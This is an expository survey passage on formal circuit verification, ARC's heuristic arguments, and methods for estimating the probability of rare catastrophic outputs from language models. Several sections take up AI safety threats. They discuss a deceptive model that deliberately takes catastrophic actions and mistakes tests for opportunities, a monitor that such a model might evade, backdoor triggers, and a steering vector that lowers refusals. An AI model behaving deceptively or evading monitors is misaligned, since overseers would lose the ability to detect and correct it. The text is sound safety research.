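Automatic verification programs can already prove that a property holds for every input in a small region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to find circuits in image-recognition networks. Let $S$ contain every image within a small distance of some chosen images, and let $M_C(x)$ be the network's output when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and everything else stays at a fixed value. They certify that
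$$\|M_C(x)-M(x)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in S.$$
Unlike the bounds on average accuracy, this bound holds even for the worst-case input in $S$.

The researchers fed the same image to the full network and to a copy of the circuit, then used the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other throughout the region. They started with the whole network as the circuit and tried removing one component at a time, keeping any component whose removal made the proof fail. The components were single neurons in the network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters (pattern detectors that scan the image) in the others. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sampled images.

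| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average components, sampled / certified | Time to certify a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

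The certified circuits hold throughout the region by construction. The uncertified circuits fail surprisingly often, given that certified ones need so few extra components. The sampling method took less than a second per circuit, so the guarantee adds a lot of computing time even for these networks.

Hadad and colleagues also certify that a circuit still matches the network when the values replacing the other components change. A circuit might match when those components are set to zero but not when they take other values. The certificate covers every combination of values they can take as the input varies over a region. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found using zeros or means as replacement values met this standard, depending on the dataset and method. Such a certificate limits the effect of the unexplained components only for inputs in that region. A trigger outside it could push them to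 values that the certificate doesn't cover.

Certifying both properties together can also keep a search for small circuits from stopping too early. Suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the network combines them by exclusive or, which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the answer is $x_2$. Removing any single component changes the answer, but removing both copies of $x_1$ doesn't. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore keep all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen when a circuit must have both properties, if the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region and any mixture of those values is also possible.

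They certify that a circuit agrees with a network, but both could be wrong about the image. They also acknowledge that verification tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but expect the tools to improve.

### Can anyone specify harm?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want formal guarantees for AI systems that people rely on for safety. Critical infrastructure already has to meet strict standards, and they argue that AI systems that become equally critical should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to show that their system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability. They think research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

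A guarantee about effects on the world needs a mathematical model of how the system influences the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. An explanation of the network could help with the proof, but it doesn't supply the specification.

One objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification. Unlike "output the largest number", "don't cause serious harm" has no exact meaning. The same paragraph about a virus could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and the harm might depend on what someone does with it months later. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can cover any aspect of performance, but only once someone has formally specified it. A valid proof based on a bad specification could make people confident in a dangerous system.

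A defender of the programme can reply that developers don't have to define harm in general, because they can forbid a broader class of behaviour that is easier to define. For example, engineers can require a controller to keep a chemical reactor below a certain temperature without listing all the ways an overheated reactor might hurt people. Testing also requires a definition of failure, but a tester can decide whether a strange output counts after seeing it, whereas a proof requires a definition that covers every input in advance.

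That reply works well for a reactor controller, where a few physical limits rule out most of the danger. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because no simple rule separates its harmful answers from its useful ones. Developers could use a catastrophe detector as the specification and try to prove that no input in $S$ makes the assistant produce an output that the detector labels catastrophic. But the proof would not rule out harmful outputs that the detector misses.

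## The view that explanations should be heuristic arguments

A heuristic argument reaches an estimate by assuming no structure except what someone has pointed out, and the estimate changes when someone points out more. Unlike a proof, it doesn't have to rule out every interaction that could spoil its conclusion. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, present it as a possible third way to analyse networks, alongside proof and interpretability. A computer could check such an argument, as it can check a proof, and nobody would need to understand it. The conclusion would stay open to revision, as most interpretability findings do. Most of the paper's examples come from pure mathematics, where people have long used such arguments informally.

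### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are two primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number $x$ up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, but it is extremely hard to calculate the probability that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime. Under the presumption of independence, someone who can estimate $\mathbb P(A)$ and $\mathbb P(B)$, but knows of no relation between $A$ and $B$, should start from
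$$\mathbb P(A\text{ and }B)\approx\mathbb P(A)\,\mathbb P(B).$$
Each $x$ then has a chance of about $1/\ln^2 N$ of starting a pair, which gives an estimate of about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs.

The next step is to correct for known relations. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so $x+2$ is a multiple of 3 half the time rather than a third, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Larger primes have similar but smaller effects. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%. There are 8,169 pairs up to a million. Adding $1/\ln^2 x$ over all $x$ in that range gives about 6,250 before the corrections and about 8,250 after them.

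Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. The uncorrected version predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. A much more serious error can come from a relation that everyone has missed. The same argument applied to $x$ and $x+1$ predicts about 6,250 pairs of consecutive primes below a million, and assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a probability from a heuristic argument reflects only the uncertainty due to chance, not the risk that somebody will later notice a relation that changes the answer.

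### Carrying averages through a network

The same default can estimate a network's average output. In a small example network, each unit adds or multiplies two earlier values, and the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest method, mean propagation, computes an estimated mean $\mu_k$ for each unit $k$ in order:
$$x_k=x_i+x_j:\ \mu_k=\mu_i+\mu_j,\qquad x_k=x_ix_j:\ \mu_k=\mu_i\mu_j.$$
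The rule for sums is exact if the earlier means are right, but the rule for products also presumes that the two earlier values are independent.

Suppose the inputs are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the network computes $a=z_1+z_2$ and $b=1+z_2$ and then outputs $ab$. Mean propagation gives $\mu_a=0$ and $\mu_b=1$, so its estimate for the output is 0. But $a$ and $b$ tend to rise together because both contain $z_2$, and covariance propagation accounts for this. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is the estimated covariance of units $i$ and $j$, the rules for a product $x_k=x_ix_j$ become
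$$\mu_k=\mu_i\mu_j+\sigma_{ij},\qquad \sigma_{k\ell}=\sigma_{i\ell}\,\mu_j+\mu_i\,\sigma_{j\ell}.$$
For a sum, $\sigma_{k\ell}=\sigma_{i\ell}+\sigma_{j\ell}$. In the example, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the variance of $z_2$, which is 1, so the estimate becomes $0\times1+1=1$, the correct average.

The second product rule is also a presumption. How a product varies with a third unit depends on how all three vary together, and the rule assumes that there is no three-way relation beyond what the pairs imply. This assumption fails, for example, when a network computes $z^6$ from one input by forming $s=z^2$, then $t=s^2$, then $ts$. The true average output is 15, but mean propagation gives 0. Under covariance propagation, $s$ has mean 1 and variance 2, and $t$ has mean $1+2=3$ and covariance $2+2=4$ with $s$, so the estimated average output is $3\times1+4=7$.

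The missing 8 is the third cumulant of $s$. The joint third cumulant of three variables is the average product of their deviations from their means $\mu_X$, $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_Z$:
$$\kappa(X,Y,Z)=\mathbb E\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big].$$
It measures the three-way relation that the means and covariances leave out, and it equals 8 when all three variables are $s$. There are similar terms for four or more variables. Cumulant propagation tracks only the terms it is told to track and sets the rest to zero, so an argument in this setting is a list of those terms. The choice of terms matters because even a network with a million units has about half a trillion pairs and far more triples.

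### What a heuristic estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$ and returns a best guess, written here as $G(Y\mid\Pi)$. It resembles a program that checks proofs, in that somebody else has to find the arguments. But a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always gives an answer. They want it to have six properties:

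- The estimate of a constant is that constant: $G(c\mid\Pi)=c$.
- Estimates are linear: $G(aX+bY\mid\Pi)=a\,G(X\mid\Pi)+b\,G(Y\mid\Pi)$.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone who can prove $Y\ge0$ can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of $Y$ at or above zero, whatever other arguments $\Pi$ contains.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
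- If nothing in $\Pi$ relates $X$ to $Y$, then $G(XY\mid\Pi)=G(X\mid\Pi)\,G(Y\mid\Pi)$.

The conditions about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or relates two quantities. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation has all of them except respect for proofs.

A small example reproduces the failure. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that $X$ and $Y$ have covariance 0.9, as do $Y$ and $Z$. The covariance of $X$ and $Z$ hasn't been computed, so the method sets it to zero. Then
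$$G\big((X-2Y+Z)^2\big)=1+4+1-4(0.9)-4(0.9)+2(0)=-1.2,$$
although a square can't be negative. In a safety setting, the same fault could produce a negative probability of catastrophe. Replacing negative estimates with zero would discard the information behind them, and a simple version of that repair breaks linearity. A better default in this example is to assume that $X$ and $Z$ are related only through $Y$, which makes their covariance $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ and the estimate 0.42. But for relations among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues didn't know of a repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

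Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no polynomial-time estimator for circuits can be linear, respect proofs and always keep its estimates between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. If P = PP, there would be fast algorithms for counting problems that most complexity theorists believe have none. The theorem doesn't rule out the original six properties, which require a sensible estimate only after somebody has supplied the relevant proof. Without such a proof, an efficient estimator that is linear and respects proofs will sometimes give probabilities below 0 or above 1, unless P = PP.

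### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Before computing any digits, the estimator should count each one as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. The sixth decimal digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

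Learning one digit does not change the estimate for the others. Someone who treated the digits as a sample would lower the estimate for the unseen digits after a run of low ones. Under a heuristic argument of the kind these researchers want, the estimate would fall only if somebody identified a reason for the digits to be low. This is the main difference between such an argument and testing a network on random inputs, which relies on unseen inputs resembling the ones already seen.

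Before seeing the first digit, nobody should expect the estimate to rise rather than fall, because anyone with a reason to expect a rise should already have raised it. Iterated estimation formalises this by requiring that, for any set of arguments $\Pi$ and any subset $\Pi'$ of it,
$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi').$$
A second property, error orthogonality, requires that for any quantities $X$ and $Y$ and any subsets $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ of $\Pi$,
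$$G\Big(\big(Y-G(Y\mid\Pi)\big)\cdot G(X\mid\Pi_1)\ \Big|\ \Pi_2\Big)=0.$$
The first factor is the error of the better-informed estimate, and the second is an estimate of $X$ based on fewer arguments. If the two were predictably related, adding a multiple of the second to the better-informed estimate would improve it.

Both properties are hard to use as tests. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by treating any question about its own output as a special case. The researchers therefore also tried a more objective standard, which requires errors to average out over a known distribution of problems. They show that a linear estimator that meets this standard exactly is #P-hard to compute (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any logic puzzle) for one such problem, estimating the average product of several related normally distributed variables. Approximate versions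 are feasible under some assumptions.

### Surprise accounting

ARC proposes to measure in bits how much of a behaviour an argument explains, since a good estimate alone doesn't show this. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, and the total surprise has two parts:
$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$
The explanation's own surprise is the number of things in it that "just worked out" and could have been otherwise. This corresponds roughly to the length of a proof, and the surprise that remains corresponds to the looseness of the bound. Because both are in bits, researchers can add them and compare explanations.

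ARC's example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits.

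We can first note that the last gate is an OR gate rather than an AND gate, which takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE. If we treat the inputs as independent coin flips, this happens a quarter of the time, so each TRUE now has probability 3/4. The remaining surprise is $256\log_2(4/3)\approx106.25$ bits, for a total of 107.25.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. At the seven later pairs, either both connections have one or neither does. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair, and brings the explanation to 16 bits. The two halves now tend to disagree. Counterparts start as opposites, with a correlation of $-1$. If one of two matching gates is AND and the other OR, opposite inputs give opposite outputs,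 but if both are the same type, their outputs agree half the time. The explanation still treats the gate types as random, so each layer of gates halves the correlation, and after three layers it is $-1/8$. Both halves are then FALSE with probability $\tfrac14(1-\tfrac18)=0.21875$, so the probability of TRUE is 0.78125. The remaining surprise is $256\log_2(1/0.78125)\approx91.17$ bits, and the total is 107.17 bits.

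Finally, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. This adds 7 more bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, and "this or not this" is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

| The explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
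| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full explanation happens to be a proof, but the two partial ones are not. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and saves only 15.08, but the much larger saving that follows depends on it. ARC hopes to find explanations of real networks automatically, by adjusting the parameters of a generic explanation to reduce total surprise. The toy circuit suggests that such a search could get stuck, since a crucial step may bring almost no improvement on its own.

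ARC also uses the score to judge roughly when to stop looking, by comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. They built this circuit by choosing the top half at random and then copying and negating it, so they knew that, barring a fluke, there was nothing more to find after 23 bits. For a trained network, the selection is the whole training process. ARC therefore expects to need to develop the explanation in parallel with training, partly to account for any backdoors (triggers planted in the network).

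### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

This programme depends on heuristic explanations existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposes a no-coincidence principle, under which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those leaving remainder 1. Mathematicians now have a convincing heuristic explanation, though they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the unproven Riemann hypothesis.

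ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two different inputs to the same output. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that maps $3n$-bit strings to $3n$-bit strings, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier $V$ satisfies
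$$\forall C:\ P(C)\Rightarrow\exists\pi\ \ V(C,\pi)=1,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{C}\big[\exists\pi\ \ V(C,\pi)=1\big]\le0.01.$$
Here $\pi$ is advice about the circuit, and the first condition requires its length to be at most polynomial in the size of $C$. The probability is over random reversible circuits. In words, every circuit with the property has a short explanation that the verifier accepts, and the verifier accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

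The property counts as an outrageous coincidence because it requires that none of the $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros produce an output ending in $n$ zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output, so the chance that none did would be about
$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$
For $n=10$ that is about one in $10^{445}$. Some circuits do have the property, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

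ARC first considered circuits that always output 1. That version was uninteresting, partly because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without using the explanation. Such sampling is useless in the final version, because violations of the property can be far too rare to find by trying inputs.

However, an accepted explanation does not establish the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no apparent pattern. Only $2^n$ inputs matter, and the chance that none is a counterexample is about $1/e$, or 37%. The verifier has to accept every such circuit with the property, and ARC expects that it will also accept many without it. In a safety case, an accepted explanation would be a reason to think the absence of failures is plausible, which is much weaker than a reason to think there are none.

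The conjecture also provides no way to find the explanation, even though it implies that one exists and that a computer can check it quickly. It is still a strong claim. Changing 99% to 100% would make it equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists disbelieve. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* offers a proof that, under an extra assumption, even a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it is false, ARC may give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in this sense.

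The principle covers only coincidences that occur much more often than expected by chance. Hilton explains that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are about a thousand such possibilities, and if each should occur 1% of the time, around ten of them should occur for no reason.

### How close are these arguments to proofs?

Heuristic arguments in number theory have a good record, but Fermat's last theorem shows why it would be a mistake to treat them as proofs with a few steps missing. It states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is above 2. A heuristic argument treats being a sum of two $n$th powers and being an $n$th power as unrelated. For $n=4$ it gives a 2.8% chance of a solution, and successive corrections change this to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and then 2.2%. These revisions are small, and checking more small cases quickly brings the chance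 close to zero.

For $n=3$, the same argument puts the probability of a solution at 1. It predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, and there are none. That isn't very alarming, since the argument gives a probability of about 5% to finding none. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and Christiano and colleagues note that careful analysis shows every large solution must arise this way from a smaller one. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. They regard such a reversal as unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has no solutions either. The heuristic argument predicted infinitely many, spread very thinly, and a counterexample proved Euler wrong in 1988.

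Their billiards example is closer to the problem of rare failures. Fifteen balls start at random positions in the left half of a frictionless table, each moving in a random direction. If the balls are treated as independent, each soon has almost exactly a 50% chance of being in either half, and the remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. But the balls might all start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, each in its own lane, so that by time $t$ none has hit another or crossed the line. The probability of this falls only as $1/t^{15}$, so in the long run it accounts for most of the bias. The estimate of 50% is still excellent, but the probability of a catastrophe is more like the tiny bias, and the estimate of that is wrong by a growing factor because the presumption of independence ignores this arrangement.

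A heuristic argument can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 1,000 terms, each $+1$ or $-1$ with no apparent pattern, and the true total is $-20$. The default estimate is 0. Someone who wants a high estimate can find 400 terms that equal $+1$ and present only those, which raises the estimate to 400. A proof cannot be misused this way, because a valid bound holds no matter who chose to present it.

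Letting an opponent reply does not always help. Suppose instead that a third of the terms are $+2$ and the rest are $-1$, so that they sum to zero. If two debaters take turns revealing one term each, every round adds 2 and subtracts 1, so the estimate rises until the $+2$s run out. Christiano and colleagues conclude that anyone who receives arguments from an untrusted source must also account for how that source selected them, which a heuristic estimator doesn't do. They hope that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. In a safety case, the developer who chooses which structure to report may also want a low estimate of risk, so the selection problem would need an answer even if that hope proved correct.

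ARC's answer to the threat of undiscovered structure is to search for it thoroughly enough to make the conclusion robust. This is reasonable for twin primes, which mathematicians have studied for generations without finding anything to overturn the estimate. Nobody has searched a newly trained network that thoroughly, and there is no accepted measure of how thorough a search must be. In a later overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a better argument would explain the failure. ARC's clearest successes are with networks whose weights are random, where it looks for estimators that do at least as well as sampling. For the kind of structure that training creates, the same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

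### The max-of-k networks again

ARC's heuristic estimate for the max-of-k networks roughly follows the cubic proof, which guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% when the true figure was 99.92%. The estimate comes much closer to the true figure because it approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound.

The improvement comes from errors that mostly cancel. If 100 errors of $+1$ or $-1$ add up inside a network, a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total of 100. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that their total reaches 50 is about one in 3.5 million. But if a single hidden cause gives them all the same sign, that chance is one half.

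A proved bound of 95.3% cannot be higher than the true accuracy, but a heuristic estimate can. An estimate of 99.99% would understate the error rate by a factor of eight, and a reader could not tell this from the number alone. In the max-of-k networks, running every input can reveal such a mistake. Heuristic arguments are more useful for quantities that sampling cannot feasibly estimate. Christiano and colleagues point out that telling a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ would take about $2^{256}$ samples, while for many circuits a heuristic argument can distinguish them with exponentially less work.

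## Estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe without waiting to see one

Because heuristic arguments can in principle reach probabilities too small for sampling, ARC hopes to use them to support tail claims about failures nobody has observed. The quantity to estimate is the probability that the catastrophe detector $C$ flags the output of the model $M$ on an input from the distribution $D$. Since $C$ returns only 0 or 1, this probability is also an average:
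$$\mathbb P_{x\sim D}(C(M(x))=1)=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))].$$

A small enough value could be used directly in a safety case, but ARC mainly wants the number for training. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which one process adjusts $D$ to make the average as high as possible while another adjusts $M$ to make it as low as possible. This requires a great many estimates, so each must take little compute.

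### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose $C$ flags an output only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Someone who understands $M$, $C$ and $D$ well enough to know that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples, or nearly three million years of traffic at a billion queries a day. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million samples, so three million are enough for a rough answer.

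This shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC uses the example only as an illustration and expects the structure of real networks to be far more complicated. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as unreadable, but it would still be useful if an algorithm could use it to compute the estimate.

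The estimate can also be useful even if it is quite inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to take by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes them on purpose and will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-40}$ for the harmless model and $10^{-12}$ for the deceptive one. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of a million would still distinguish the two models.

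The detector can be imperfect too. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each proposed action. This model would have more time than $M$ had, and could question $M$ and run experiments. A detector that catches only a small fraction of catastrophic actions would still give the deceptive model a higher score. But the method fails if $M$ can find actions that the detector has no chance of catching, or if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes. ARC doesn't yet know how to build a good enough detector, but thinks the estimation problem is more likely to make the plan fail.

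### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, each of which chose every token independently, for example from English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token $t$ as its top prediction for the next token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens whose probability of being the top prediction was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They measured these probabilities by running the models on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method could use only as much computation as $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs, in which even the most common of these tokens would probably never be the top prediction.

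Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then
$$\mathbb P_{x\sim p}(M(x)=t)=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb 1[M(x)=t]\right].$$
If an input that triggers the event is a thousand times as common under $q$ as under $p$, each time it is drawn counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The first method builds $q$ by favouring individual tokens that raise the logit of $t$. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

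The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any input that produces $t$. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the logit of $t$ and the highest logit follows a normal distribution, and estimates how often the gap closes. The other applies the presumption of independence by splitting each of $n$ sampled final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$, and combining every $a$ with every $b$. This gives $n^2$ artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them for which the model would output $t$. With $2^{16}$ samples there are $2^{32}$ combinations, enough in principle to detect a probability of $10^{-9}$.

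If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $q$, the score is
$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1,$$
which depends only on the ratio of the two and is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. This asymmetry is useful for safety because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Both importance sampling methods beat the method that recombines activations, which in turn beat fitting a bell curve. Fitting a bell curve did barely better than a well-chosen constant estimate. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one based on single tokens did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

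The scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform. Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the score is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody preparing a safety case would have those true probabilities. Wu and Hilton also point out that a dangerous single token would be easy to filter out, whereas the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world.

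*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in the recombination method: uncorrelated parts need not be independent. If $a$ is equally likely to be $-1$, 0 or 1, and $b=a^2$, the two are uncorrelated, yet $a$ determines $b$. Recombining them would produce pairs such as $a=0$, $b=1$ that never occur in the network.

Despite the result, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why the organisation still prefers methods like activation extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, as red-teaming does, and sometimes this is infeasible. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy because the hash behaves like a random function. Importance sampling also adds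 little to training, since lowering its estimate amounts to training on the bad inputs it found. Training against an estimate that doesn't depend on such inputs might lower the probability of failures that no red team can trigger.

### Rare answers to a known query

Importance sampling has since worked on larger models and more realistic harms, though for a different probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model's answer to a given query is harmful. The same query can produce many different answers because language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability.

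They began with 313 harmful requests that made no attempt to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. The estimates generally matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

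Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimates. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. Neither wording was meant to trick the model. A low estimate for one query is therefore poor evidence about other queries with the same meaning.

Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to make predictions about queries they haven't tested. If $F(\tau)$ is the proportion of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds $\tau$ is
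$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$
For example, if one query in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a thousand queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The team estimated $F$ from 30% of their paraphrased queries and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% quite accurately. This was a fairly easy test because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every query in the second group closely resembled one in the first.

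Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had already used extreme value theory to forecast the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller evaluation. According to Angell and colleagues, measuring the chance of any harmful answer by sampling would have taken too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one hand-written harmful answer instead. The newer method from Angell and colleagues avoids this substitution but requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

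Both projects show that researchers can estimate the probability of some failures that are too rare for an ordinary evaluation to catch. Their methods suit failures in the tail of the distribution of familiar requests. But if a deceptive model misbehaves only after a trigger, and no query contains the trigger, even a correct estimate will be close to zero for every query.

### The matching sampling principle

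ARC's more ambitious goal is an estimator that works from a network's structure and is never worse than random sampling. Let $M_\theta$ now stand for the model and the catastrophe detector combined, with weights $\theta$ and random bits $x$ as input. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, or 10,000 runs for $\varepsilon=0.01$, gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$.

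ARC conjectures that every network architecture has an estimator $\mathbb G$ that can do as well. For any weights $\theta$, there should be an explanation $\pi$, not much longer than the list of weights, that lets $\mathbb G$ meet three conditions for every $\varepsilon$:

- Its running time is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\text{Time}(M_\theta)$, the time that sampling would take.
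- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M_\theta(x)]$.
- It is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

This first version of the matching sampling principle has a loophole, because the explanation $\pi$ could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input $c$, called the context. The explanation must be fixed before $c$ is drawn at random, and the estimator must then be accurate on average over contexts:
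$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(\mathbb G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
With enough possible contexts, a list of all the answers would be too long to count as an explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose a heuristic argument gives an estimated average output of 0 for a network with $n$-bit inputs, and contains no other information about the network's structure. The estimator then runs the network on 100 different inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator must return
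$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$
because the runs reveal only 100 of the $2^n$ outputs and the argument provides no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists. The estimator can return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

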